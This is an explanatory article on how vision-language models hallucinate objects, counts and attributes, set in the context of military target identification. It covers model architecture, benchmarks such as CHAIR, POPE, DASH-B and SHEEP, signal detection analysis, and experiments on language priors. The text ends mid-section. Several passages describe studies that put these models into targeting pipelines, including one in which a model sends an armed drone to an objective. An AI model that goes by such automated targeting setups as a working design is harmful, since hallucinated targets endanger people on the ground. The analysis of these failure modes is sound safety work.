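# Object and attribute hallucination in vision-language models as a hazard in target identification

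## How a vision-language model can name a target that is not there

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and produces text. A user can give it a photograph and ask what is in it, how many people stand beside the truck or whether the truck is damaged, and it answers in ordinary sentences. Some answers report an object that is not in the image, such as a rifle, and these can read exactly like correct answers. Researchers call this error object hallucination. They call it attribute hallucination when the object is there but the model gives it a property, state or count that the image does not support.

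Target identification is the step at which a person or machine decides what an object is and whether it belongs to a class that a force may attack. Automatic target recognition software has helped with this for decades, mostly using detectors trained on a fixed list of vehicles. These detectors do badly on objects outside the list. VLMs learn from a far wider range of pictures and text, so Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025) tested them on military vehicles that a detector had no label for. Their study, *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, has two co-authors at the US Army Research Laboratory.

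### From pixels to words

Most VLMs consist of a vision encoder, a connector and a large language model. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes this layout for one open model family.

The vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises its appearance and surroundings. This stage can lose a lot of detail. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 takes an input 896 pixels square and divides it into patches 14 pixels square, which gives 4,096 vectors. The model then averages neighbouring vectors until 256 remain, so each one represents a block 56 pixels across. If a vehicle is 60 pixels long in a drone frame 3,840 pixels wide, resizing shrinks it to 14 pixels, the width of one patch, and it shares a vector with everything else in a block four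 times as wide. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that the fixed resolution can make text unreadable and small objects disappear. Cutting a large image into crops and encoding each one separately is a partial remedy described in the same report, though this is slower.

The connector converts the encoder's vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. In Qwen3-VL a small network also merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, write the whole model as a single formula:

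VLM(x, σ) = LM(FLAT(CONN(ψ(x)), φ(σ)))

Here ψ is the encoder applied to the image x, CONN is the connector, φ turns the text σ into vectors, FLAT joins the two sequences end to end, and LM is the language model. To measure how the connector changes the image's representation, Li and colleagues compared each image's nearest neighbours among other images before and after this step. About half the neighbours stayed the same in two of the three models, but nearly 90% of the ranking changed in Qwen2.5-VL. Reordering does not always mean loss, since Qwen2.5-VL was better at retrieving photographs of birds with the vectors from after the connector than with those from before it, though the other two models were worse. In a patch-by-patch test that bears more directly on hallucination, Li and colleagues trained another network to rebuild the encoder's vectors from the connector's output. The places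 where it failed worst tended to coincide with questions that the VLM got wrong. For example, LLaVA gave "18" as the fifth number in a photograph, and several of the patches that held the true answer were among the worst recovered.

In the Qwen 2.5 VL models, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the image vectors go into the language model's context in the same way as the vectors for text tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that keeps the image out of the text sequence and lets the text draw on it in 12 of 48 layers. The 12-billion-parameter model in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has no separate vision encoder and uses one matrix multiplication to map raw image patches into the language model's vector space. All of these models write their answers in the same way.

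They write one token at a time. Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, give the probability of a whole answer y, for image tokens v and instruction tokens t, as a product:

Pr(y | v, t) = ∏ₖ Pr(yₖ | y₁, …, yₖ₋₁, v, t)

At each step, the language model scores every token in its vocabulary (about 262,000 for Gemma 4). The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program picks a token, often the most likely one, appends it to the text and runs the next step with that token as part of the input.

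Some token is always the most likely, even when the image contains no useful evidence. After the words "a soldier at a checkpoint, holding a", the word "rifle" is a good guess even without an image. This expectation from text alone is called the language prior. The image should correct it, and usually does, but next-token prediction includes no separate test of whether the image supports the word. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues illustrate the failure with a caption that correctly names some cups and then adds a bottle, which they attribute mainly to the preceding words in the caption.

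### Where the unsupported word enters

Errors can start in any of these parts. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) lists as sources of error the limited capacity of the encoder, the connector, the knowledge stored in the language model, the quality of the training examples and the training objective. These are hard to tell apart from the model's output, because the wrong sentence is the same whether the encoder lost a vehicle or the language model overrode the visual evidence of it.

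The user's prompt can also lead a model to name an absent object. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) includes questions about, say, the colour of an object that is plausible in the scene but absent, so that any direct answer accepts a false premise. Even a small change in wording can affect the output. *Watch Closely* (2025) reports that replacing the opening "In this picture," with "On the road," significantly shifted a model's word probabilities. Military prompts can be far more leading. In *Synthesizing the Kill Chain*, Barkley, George and Barati Farimani (2026) asked VLMs to check a detector's output. Their prompt puts the word "tank" in the context before the model responds, by first stating that the detector has identified a military tank in the image and then asking the model to confirm or deny this.

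The model's own earlier words are also part of its context, so a mistake in them becomes input for what it writes next. Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, placed a false description in a conversation and then asked about the image. When short answers were required, accuracy fell by at least 31 percentage points for the open models of that time and by about 8 for GPT-4V. Within a single caption, *HaloProbe* (2026) found that hallucinated objects tend to come late. This may be partly because captions leave the hard objects until last, since *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that hallucinations appear earlier when the prompt asks for small objects first. The late position therefore may not mean that the model drifts away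 from the image as it writes.

### Four kinds of error

When someone searches an image for live threats, a false alarm means reporting a target that is absent, and a miss means failing to report one that is present. The table matches the main errors to these two outcomes.

| Error | Example | Result | The reverse case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object hallucination | A rifle in the hands of a man who carries nothing | False alarm | None: leaving out a real rifle is an omission, and a miss |
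| Attribute hallucination | An intact armoured vehicle called destroyed | Miss | A wreck called operational: false alarm |
| Count error | Three people counted as five | Two false alarms | Five people counted as three: two misses |
| Misclassification | An excavator called a tank | False alarm | A tank called an excavator: miss |

A count error is an attribute hallucination about number. It has its own row because a count can feed directly into an estimate of enemy strength or likely civilian harm. The consequences also depend on what the error is about. For example, a model that hallucinates a red cross on the side of a real missile truck will probably fail to identify the truck as a target.

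Papers differ on which errors are object hallucinations and which are attribute hallucinations. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) treats calling a cat a dog as an attribute hallucination. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) classes errors in both the type and the number of objects as object hallucinations, whereas *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) counts quantity as an attribute. Two benchmarks that report an "object hallucination rate" may therefore be counting different mistakes.

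Misclassification and object hallucination are especially easy to confuse because both can produce the same answer. If a model answers yes to "is there a tank?" and the scene holds only an excavator, a yes/no benchmark records an absent object. Only someone who looks at the image can tell whether the excavator prompted the answer or nothing did. Some evidence suggests that real objects prompt false answers often enough to matter. In *Contrast Where It Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) masked a real object, other than the one asked about, that had drawn an older model's attention, and some of its false "yes" answers became correct.

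### Where a VLM sits in target identification

One use of a VLM is to check a detector's box. In the system that Barkley and colleagues built and tested on footage from the video game *Battlefield 6*, a detector called Grounding DINO searches each clip for "military tank". It passes the highest-scoring frame to the VLM if the score exceeds 0.6, and the VLM accepts or rejects the detection. Because the VLM sees only the frames that the detector passes on, it cannot raise an alarm on any other frame or recover a tank that the detector missed. It can still reject a real tank or accept a false one. In the system that Ranasinghe and colleagues built, the detector looks only for "vehicle" and the VLM names whatever is in the box, so there is no second label to contradict the VLM if it misclassifies the object.

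A VLM can also describe a scene for an analyst. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) pairs a well-known set of radar images of vehicles with short captions such as "T-72, a tracked medium main battle tank" and "D7, a tracked medium tractor bulldozer". These captions attach properties to a class name. They describe several vehicles, including the BMP-2, as "amphibious", which one could hardly tell from a radar image. If a model trained on such captions names the wrong vehicle, it will probably also give the wrong properties, and the extra detail may make the report look better founded than it is.

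A vision-language model seems most dangerous when another model uses its text to choose a target. Barkley and colleagues also tested this arrangement. A "scout" VLM looked at three objectives and wrote a report on each. A "commander" model received only the reports, not the images, and sent a single armed drone to one objective. In one run, Gemma3-12B, as scout, described an operational T-64 tank as destroyed, and the commander sent the drone to a truck. In another, Gemma3-4B, as commander, received accurate reports but still sent the drone to the truck, citing an overturned M1A2 Abrams tank that appeared in none of them. A model can therefore name an absent object even when it works only from text, and a human who checked only the scout's work in the second run would have found nothing wrong.

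### A box with a score, and a sentence

A detector outputs a rectangle, a label and a score. A reviewer can look inside the rectangle. An engineer can raise the minimum score that counts as a detection, which gives fewer false alarms but more misses. The engineer can plot this trade-off before anyone uses the system.

The score deserves limited trust. Ranasinghe and colleagues found that their detector drew usable boxes around unfamiliar vehicles with scores in the hundredths or thousandths, while in the game footage it identified excavators and trucks as tanks with scores above 0.6. Describing the target in words does not change the form of the output, either. *An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* (Palladino, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that lets a non-technical user define a target in plain words, first applied to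 finding unexploded munitions on runways. The system still produces boxes, with scores that it revises as overlapping frames come in.

A VLM can describe details in a sentence that a bounding box cannot record. Barkley and colleagues point out that it can take account of a missing main gun or the features of a civilian construction vehicle. But a sentence such as "two soldiers with rifles stand beside an operational T-72" makes claims about number, occupation, weapons, vehicle type and condition, gives no coordinates for any of them, and states them all with the same assurance. The model computes probabilities for possible next words as it writes. In *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence*, Sanogo and Ardiccioni (2025) treat a wide spread in these probabilities, along with hedges such as "appears" and "might", as signs of doubt. But a word's probability is not quite the probability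 of the object, because "tank", "T-72" and "armoured" can split the probability between them even when the vehicle itself is not in doubt.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct, so about 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence should be right. Abstention is declining to answer because the evidence is insufficient. Developers train for abstention to some degree, and Google DeepMind includes examples of hedging and refusal in Gemma 4's training data to reduce hallucination. A deployment can undo this training by leaving the model no way to abstain, as in the *Battlefield 6* study, where the checking prompt allows only "CONFIRM" or "DENY".

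### Sensitivity and response bias

A system can make errors because it distinguishes targets poorly from other things or because it reports targets too readily. Accuracy alone does not separate these causes, but signal detection theory, which psychologists use for human observers, does. It uses the hit rate (the share of present targets that the observer reports) and the false-alarm rate (the share of target-free cases in which the observer reports a target). The function z converts each rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

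d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Sensitivity, d', is zero for an observer who cannot tell target from non-target, and it grows as the difference between the two rates increases. Response bias, c, is zero for a neutral observer, negative for one who tends to answer "target" and positive for one who tends to answer "non-target". The formulas assume that the evidence is normally distributed with equal spread in both kinds of case, which a single pair of rates cannot confirm. Because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, a perfect score on a small test gives no finite d'.

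An observer with 90% hits and 30% false alarms has z values of about 1.28 and −0.52, so d' is about 1.8 and c is about −0.38. A neutral observer with the same sensitivity has z values of about +0.9 and −0.9, which means about 82% hits and 18% false alarms. The first observer gets about eight more percentage points of hits and twelve more of false alarms, but is no better at telling targets from non-targets.

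Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how rare targets are. If 10 of 1,000 frames contain a target, the biased observer finds 9 and raises 297 false alarms, while the neutral observer finds about 8 and raises about 180. Most alarms are false in both cases, and only higher sensitivity, or a much stricter criterion that misses many more targets, would change that.

Real models can show a similar bias toward answering yes. *Contrast Where It Matters* reports that the 2023 model LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes for 1,200 of 1,263 objects that were present and for 453 of 1,500 that were absent but plausible in the scene. Those rates, 95% and 30%, give a sensitivity (d') of about 2.2 and a bias (c) of about −0.56. The hit rate is slightly inflated because the count includes only present objects that remained visible after the image was resized. An unbiased observer with the same sensitivity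 would have answered yes for about 14% of the absent objects, so roughly half of the model's false alarms are associated with its bias toward yes.

This calculation works because every question had a yes or no answer and the number of absent objects was fixed in advance. A free description has no such total, because there is no limit to the things a model could have mentioned but did not. For captions, researchers have to use another measure, such as the share of mentioned objects that are absent, which cannot be used in the formula for d'.

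## How often models report absent objects, wrong counts and wrong attributes

How often vision-language models report absent objects depends heavily on the test. In 2025, the small open model PaliGemma 2 answered "yes" for about 3% of absent objects on one benchmark and 59% on another, mostly because of how researchers chose the pictures. Other tests differ in how they ask the question or what they count as an error, so readers need the scoring rule to interpret each score.

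### Scoring a caption

CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, measures object hallucination in free captions. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, built it on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which people have outlined and named the objects. A program picks out the object words in a caption and uses a list of synonyms to map them to COCO's 80 categories, so that "player" becomes "person". It then checks whether human annotators outlined that object in the image or mentioned it in their own captions. Two fractions come out of this:

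CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

Suppose a photograph shows a man with empty hands next to a truck, and a model writes "A man with a rifle stands beside a truck and a car." The program counts a person, a truck and a car. Only the car is absent from the image, so CHAIRᵢ is 1/3, and CHAIRₛ for this one caption is 1. The rifle is not counted because COCO has no category for firearms. If the model had left out the car and kept the rifle, the caption would have scored a perfect zero on both measures. CHAIR also does not measure attributes or number, so "three burnt-out trucks" does not count as an error when the image shows one intact truck.

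Captioning models in 2018 wrote a single short sentence, and between 7.4% and 17.7% of their captions on the standard test contained an absent object. Those rates are out of date, but the study by Rohrbach and colleagues that reported them is still useful because it showed that a model can score higher on a general quality measure while hallucinating more. Captioning researchers mostly relied on measures of similarity to human captions, such as CIDEr. In a comparison of two versions of one model, the version trained directly to raise its CIDEr score reached 117.2, compared with 107.6 for the other, but 13.6% of its captions contained an absent object, compared with 8.4%.

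CHAIR scores from current papers are not comparable with the 2018 ones because the captions are much longer. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) used 500 random COCO images and allowed up to 512 new tokens per caption. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) set the same limit and asked for a detailed description. Longer captions raise CHAIRₛ even when reliability per object is unchanged. If every object mentioned had an independent 5% chance of being absent, 14% of captions naming three objects would contain an error, compared with 40% of captions naming ten.

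A model can also lower both scores by describing less of the image. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) therefore also reports recall, the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions. In target identification, low recall means missed objects, which CHAIR scores don't measure.

### Yes-or-no questions

POPE, a 2023 benchmark, replaces captioning with questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" about COCO photographs. Half of the questions concern objects that are present. The absent objects are chosen at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or from the objects that most often appear with those in the picture. The last group is the hardest because models associate objects that often appear together, such as a fork and a knife. AMBER, also from 2023, uses about 1,000 images and adds questions about attributes,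 such as an object's state or number, and about relations between objects. It also scores free descriptions.

POPE no longer separates good models from one another. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein tested three recent open models on it in *DASH*, a paper from the ICCV 2025 computer vision conference, and the models correctly answered "no" for about 96% of the absent objects. Some of the remaining 4% comes from errors in the benchmark's labels. PaliGemma, the predecessor of PaliGemma 2, answered "yes" for 137 of the 4,500 objects that COCO's labels mark as absent. Augustin and colleagues checked all 137 pictures and found the object in 35 of them, while another 31 were unclear. The other 71 were definite false alarms, which lowers the error rate from the recorded 3.0% to 1.6%. With label errors of this size, a difference of a percentage point or two between models means very little.

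AMBER's object questions also seem close to saturated, since PaliGemma already gets 93% of them right. The rest of the DASH study argues fairly convincingly that high scores like this don't mean object hallucination is nearly solved.

### Searching for pictures that fool a model

Augustin and colleagues took 380 object names, some common and some very rare, and searched ReLAION-5B, a collection of several billion web images, for pictures that would make a model answer "yes" to "Can you see a … in this image?" when the object was absent.

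They searched in two ways. In the simpler one, a language model wrote 50 descriptions per object of scenes that tend to go with the object but do not contain it. In the other, an image generator drew a picture from each description, and an optimiser adjusted the generator's inputs to minimise

L = −log p_VLM("yes") − log(1 − p_det(object))

Here p_VLM is the probability that the VLM gives to "yes", and p_det is the confidence of a separate object detector that the object is in the picture. L is therefore low when p_VLM is high and p_det is low. The generated pictures served only as search queries. For each query, the program fetched the 20 most similar real images and kept those for which the VLM wrongly answered "yes" and the detector's confidence was below 0.1. It then fetched 50 neighbours of each remaining image to check whether similar pictures caused the same mistake, and sorted the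 images that caused it into clusters.

This search targeted three VLMs and found about 950,000 images in more than 19,000 clusters. Some of the associations are easy to follow. PaliGemma reported a cello in pictures of sheet music and a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, in pictures of bare mountainsides. Others are strange, such as a leopard in pictures of beads. One of the LLaVA-NeXT models reported a bulletproof vest in a cluster of 63 pictures that included surveillance rooms full of screens. That association is plausible because guards wear vests, but the model can answer "yes" even when nobody in the picture is wearing one.

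The detector also makes mistakes, so Augustin and colleagues checked ten random images for each object from one of the searches. The object was present in 5.2% of the images, and 7.8% were unclear. This error rate is much lower than the one they found among POPE's supposed false alarms.

POPE misses these failures because both its pictures and its absent objects come from COCO, so it doesn't test whether a model reports a leopard in a picture of beads, for example. A bigger dataset of the same kind would not necessarily help. Objects365 has 1.7 million training images, including plenty of trees, but PaliGemma mistook baobabs for a sausage and did not make that mistake on the closest matches in Objects365. The search also found far more failures for rare objects than for common ones, and COCO's 80 categories are nearly all common. Weapons and military vehicles are rare in everyday photographs,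 so the finding about rare objects may be the study's most important result for target identification, although DASH did not test it on military pictures.

Augustin and colleagues searched a huge collection for images that cause failures and found 950,000. That total shows that failures are numerous and follow patterns, but it can't be used to estimate how often a model would be wrong on a new drone image.

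DASH-B, a benchmark for comparing models, combines 1,341 of these pictures, covering 70 objects, with pictures that do contain the objects. Two people checked that the objects were missing from the 1,341. The table gives the results for models that were not used to select the pictures.

| Model | False "yes" on POPE | False "yes" on DASH-B | Accuracy on DASH-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 (3B) | 2.7% | 59.1% | 68.9% |
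| Ovis2 (8B) | 5.1% | 55.2% | 71.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 4.2% | 39.9% | 75.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.3% | 23.3% | 86.3% |

GPT-4o-mini, the only proprietary model here, has the worst POPE figure and the best DASH-B figure. Its POPE figure is unreliable because it gave a usable answer for only 77.5% of the images. Even so, a good POPE score clearly does not predict a good DASH-B score. The DASH-B rates are high partly because the absent-object pictures were chosen to be hard. Two other strong models, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2 Vision, had already wrongly reported the object in every one of them.

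Models make errors on DASH-B both because they are poor at distinguishing pictures that contain an object from pictures that don't (low sensitivity, d') and because they are biased towards answering "yes" (negative c). PaliGemma 2 recognised 96.8% of the objects that were present but had a false-alarm rate of 59.1%, which gives a d' of about 1.6 and a c of about −1.0. GPT-4o-mini had nearly the same hit rate, 95.7%, but was better at distinguishing the pictures (d' of about 2.4) and less biased towards "yes" (c of about −0.5).

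Pictures found to draw a false "yes" from one model often draw one from another, but not always. On average, those found with the three target models drew a false "yes" from Qwen2-VL-72B 18% of the time and from Llama 3.2 Vision 11% of the time. The rate for Qwen's 7-billion-parameter version was almost the same, at 19%, so making the language model ten times larger made very little difference. Using a different language model made more. LLaVA-NeXT exists with three language models attached to the same vision encoder, and their false "yes" rates were 49%, 31% and 26% on pictures found for PaliGemma using an LLM's descriptions.

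The wording of the question also affects the error rate. Augustin and colleagues asked PaliGemma about the same pictures using 11 differently worded questions, and it wrongly answered "yes" 72% of the time on average. With "Is … in the image?", which is close to the wording in its training data, the figure was 31%. Training had apparently reduced wrong "yes" answers to one phrasing more than it had improved PaliGemma's ability to tell whether the object was there. A developer who tests a model with the phrasing used in training may therefore underestimate how often it will be wrong when an operator words the question differently.

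### Several objects at once

All these yes-or-no tests ask about one object at a time, but an analyst will usually want to know everything in a scene. In *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024) drew boxes around five objects in an image and asked models to pick a class for each box from a list of 50. Models made more errors when they labelled all five objects in a single answer than when they labelled them in five separate conversations.

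Models did better when all five boxes held the same kind of object and worse when each held a different kind, or when a new kind appeared at the end of a row of identical objects. Some models, including LLaVA-7B and Gemini 1.0 Pro, copied class names in the order the prompt listed them as a shortcut. In one example, GPT-4V correctly confirmed that a whisk lay to the left of a knife when the question mentioned the whisk, but called the whisk a fork when it had to name both objects itself.

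Chen and colleagues call these errors hallucinations, but every box contained a real object, so most of them are misclassifications in the sense used here. The models tested are from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the effect has probably changed since. The row of identical objects with a different one at the end is still worth testing on newer models, because a convoy of army trucks with an ambulance at the back has the same structure.

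Chen and colleagues also tested the model with its earlier labels replaced by the correct ones before it moved on to the next box, to isolate the effect of its own earlier mistakes. They treat the result as an upper bound, since nobody corrects the model partway through its answer in actual use.

### Counts that contradict what the model knows

The best-documented attribute error is a wrong count. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) took familiar subjects, changed one countable detail in each and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" They used an image generator to draw 91 animal species from the side and then add a leg, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals, and discarded images in which the extra leg was unclear. They drew flags, boards and grids with code so that the correct count was certain.

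The test covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five scored 100% on the unaltered pictures. The table shows their average accuracy on the altered ones.

| Subject | Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1% |
| Car and shoe logos | A different number of stripes, circles or points | 6.1% |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% |
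| Chess positions | One piece removed or replaced | 26.3% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.3% |
| Optical illusions | Half of the pictures altered to reverse the correct answer | 50.9% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4% |

Average accuracy was 17.05%, and the best model, o4-mini, scored 20.25%. The average slightly overstates the models' accuracy because the illusion questions have only two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%. Without those questions, the average falls to about 11%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 3.7 were wrong on every altered animal.

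These miscounts are systematic. In 75.7% of cases, the model gave the number that would have been correct for the normal subject, such as four legs for a five-legged puma. Such answers account for roughly nine in ten of all the errors. Vo and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions about each kind of subject, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" about an animal with five, and the models were right only 25% of the time.

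The perfect score on unaltered pictures shows that the models recognised the subjects but not that they could count legs, because a model can answer "four" for an ordinary dog from memory. Counting is hard for VLMs in general, and some of the errors on logos and boards may simply be failures to count small or crowded things. Memory is the more likely explanation for most errors, though, because the wrong answers match the familiar number so often. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, which help a model recognise the subject, accuracy rose to 38% and the share of familiar answers fell to 35%. The vision encoders also seem to keep the information needed, since a simple classifier trained on their output could tell the leg counts apart with 95% accuracy.

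On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as the models used more reasoning tokens, then fell as they used even more. Letting o4-mini crop and zoom added only about two points, because it used those tools for just 30% of the questions. Models trained specifically to count, such as Molmo-72B, scored 36%, about twice as high as the five general models. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%. The low end suggests that some of the pictures are hard for anyone who has to answer quickly.

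Vo and colleagues also ran the test on GPT-5 and Grok-4, both from mid-2025, and found similarly poor and biased answers. Newer models have replaced all of these, and their scores could be much better, particularly if they zoom in by default. The older figures show that state-of-the-art models in 2025 could report a memorised number even when given the picture. A comparable error on a battlefield would be to report that a missile launcher has the standard four tubes when the one in the image has two. Nobody has shown that this happens at a similar rate, and models are less familiar with military vehicles than with dogs, so they may be less biased towards the standard number.

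Other attributes have had fewer careful tests. AMBER includes questions about an object's state, but no study comparable to that of Vo and colleagues has, for example, edited pictures of a familiar vehicle to show damage and measured how often a model still calls it intact. Such a test would be at least as useful for target identification as asking models to count legs.

### Errors written by people

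Most benchmarks of this kind depend on the models that existed when researchers built them. DASH-B contains pictures that fooled models from 2024, and a collection of hallucinated captions goes out of date with the models that wrote them. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, tried to avoid this by having people write the hallucinations. Their dataset, SHEEP, covers Chinese, English, French and Italian. It has 400 human-written answers to questions about images, 1,200 human-checked translations of those answers, and 18,400 answers from five open models, including Gemma 3, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL.

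Three annotators marked the exact words in each answer that the image did not support and labelled each error as invention, mischaracterisation, misread text, miscounting or other. Statements hedged with phrases such as "it looks like" did not count as errors. Human writers could produce miscounts and misread text on purpose, which is useful because a random sample of model answers contains few of them. The annotators agreed more often about the human-written errors than about the models' errors.

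SHEEP tests error detectors, so it does not rank models by how often they hallucinate. Its questions came from two datasets with many false premises and odd objects, such as three-legged cats, meant to mislead models. Even so, most annotations of randomly chosen model answers marked no error. The failure rates of 59% and 98% above come from pictures that researchers selected or altered because they were likely to cause errors.

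Human-written errors may also be somewhat too easy to spot. When Mickus and colleagues asked Gemma 3 to name the type of error in an answer, or to say that there was none, its choice matched at least one annotator's in 66% of the human-written cases, compared with between 46% and 57% for the five models' answers. A detector that does well on human-written errors could therefore do worse on errors that models make.

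Trained annotators looking at the same image often disagreed on whether a model had invented an object or misdescribed one that was there.

### From benchmark scores to a target report

Contamination, where a model's training data includes the test material, is difficult to rule out for any benchmark made from public pictures. COCO has been public since 2014, and many developers train on it. Vo and colleagues cite a score of 71% for o4-mini on an existing set of optical illusions, but it scored 51%, which is chance, on their own mix of classic and altered illusions. The two sets differ in other ways, but the models could name every classic illusion and recite its correct answer, so memorization probably explains part of the gap. Mickus and colleagues keep SHEEP's test labels private to guard against contamination. Some models can do well on image benchmarks even without the images.

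The images are another limitation, because COCO photographs mostly show large objects in good light at eye level. A score on them is weak evidence of how a model will perform on a vehicle a few pixels long in a thermal image, which only tests on military scenes can measure. Military scenes would not necessarily increase every kind of error. Small and blurred objects should cause more misses and misclassifications, but a bare field seen from the air also contains fewer of the everyday objects that trigger false associations.

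Yes-or-no scores do not carry over to free description either, because a question suggests an object by naming it. A model that answers "yes" to "Can you see a leopard?" might never mention a leopard if asked to describe the beads, so PaliGemma 2's 59% does not mean that it would put the absent object into 59% of its descriptions. GPT-4V showed the opposite pattern with the whisk, passing when the question supplied the name and failing when it had to find the name itself. Target identification uses both formats. In the *Battlefield 6* experiments, one model had to confirm or deny a detected tank, which is like answering a POPE question, and the scout wrote reports for the commander, which is like writing captions. To estimate how often either will be wrong, a developer needs a test in the same format that scores counts and vehicle condition as well as the objects named.

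## Experiments on language priors and visual evidence

Benchmark scores measure how often a model makes errors but do not explain the cause. One widely held explanation is that the vision encoder captures what is in the image, but the language model gives this evidence less weight than patterns it learned from text. If this is true, a better encoder would do little to reduce errors, because the language model would still underuse the visual evidence.

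Bayes' rule states the claim precisely:

posterior odds = prior odds × evidence ratio

The prior odds are the odds that an object is present before the image is considered. The evidence ratio is the probability of the visual evidence if the object is present, divided by its probability if the object is absent. Suppose the preceding words make a rifle four times as likely as no rifle, but the image is six times as likely if there is no rifle. The posterior odds are 4 × 1/6, or 2 to 3, so the chance of a rifle is 40% and the better answer is "no rifle". Now suppose the model halves the weight of the evidence in log odds, which means taking the square root of the evidence ratio. The odds become 4 × √(1/6), or about 1.6 to 1, so the chance of a rifle rises to 62% and the answer changes to "rifle".

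A model can reasonably rely on a prior when the image gives no evidence. If a truck hides the man's hands, 80% is the right estimate as long as the prior is accurate. But a prior can be wrong for a particular place. A model trained on web captions might assign a high probability to a rifle at any checkpoint, even in a country where guards don't carry rifles. It would raise false alarms there even if it used the visual evidence perfectly.

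A weak encoder can lead to the same wrong answer. If the encoder registers evidence of only about 2.4 to 1 against the rifle, and the language model gives that evidence full weight, the chance of a rifle is again 62%. An experiment can separate these two cases only by measuring what the encoder registered or by changing one factor while holding the rest fixed.

### Failed answers with and without the image

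In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the two parts of LLaVA-1.5 separately. They collected the questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly on the version of POPE with randomly chosen absent objects.

Ren and colleagues could test LLaVA's vision encoder this way because it comes from CLIP, which also has a matching text encoder. For each question LLaVA had answered incorrectly, they encoded the phrase "A photo of a [object]" and computed the cosine similarity between the phrase's vector and the image's vector, which measures how closely the two point in the same direction. They used this similarity to judge whether the object was present, and the judgement was correct for 83% of these questions. They conclude that the encoder can detect the objects and that hallucinations come mainly from the language model.

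The 83% is weaker support for this than it looks. Ren and colleagues also report a precision of 83.7% (the share of "present" judgements that were correct) and a recall of 98.3% (the share of present objects that the test found). The three figures imply that the object was present in about 82% of the failed cases, so most of LLaVA's errors were misses, and a test that always answered "present" would have scored about 82%. In the other 18%, LLaVA had reported an absent object, and the encoder test was correct only about 15% of the time. LLaVA's overall scores on this version of POPE imply a similar split, with misses making up about 81% of its errors.

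The experiment is therefore good evidence that CLIP detects some objects that LLaVA misses. For object hallucination in the strict sense, however, it suggests the opposite of the paper's conclusion, because the encoder usually made the same mistake as the full model.

Ren and colleagues' other experiment compared LLaVA-1.5-7B's output with the output of its language model when given only the text. They measured the difference between the two sets of token probabilities, p and q, with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

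D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log[p(y) / q(y)]

The measure is zero when the model's outputs with and without the image are identical, and grows as they differ more. It averaged 1.20 when LLaVA answered correctly and 0.46 when it did not, so the image changed the output much less in the failed cases. In one example, a larger version of LLaVA was given a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs and produced the word "seven", as it did without the picture.

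A model would produce this pattern if it underweighted its visual evidence or if it had little visual evidence to weigh. The word "prior" may also mislead here, because most of the errors were misses. In most of them, the text alone presumably favoured "no", which is different from expecting a plausible object.

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) distinguishes between reading information from a model's internal representations and changing those representations to see what happens. Only a change tests whether the model's answer depends on the information. Several experiments have tested this by changing either the model or its input.

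### False statements and false premises

*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested three models with prompts that overstated the number of objects in a picture, for example by asking for a description of four waterlilies when there were three. The models often corrected the number when the picture held only a few objects, but they increasingly repeated the overstated number as the number of objects grew.

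That result alone could reflect a sensible use of a prior, because large groups are harder to count, which weakens the visual evidence, and what users say about their own pictures is usually true. The researchers then switched off a small set of attention heads, components that pass information from one token to another, without retraining the model or altering the image. The errors fell by at least 40%, and the models more often corrected the number to match the picture. For those corrected answers, the necessary information must already have reached the language model, and copying from the prompt had displaced it. This is probably the clearest causal evidence for the underweighting claim, although it covers only counting.

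A prompt can also assume a falsehood without stating it, as in a false-premise question about an object that is not in the image. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) points out that the model then has to detect the object's absence itself.

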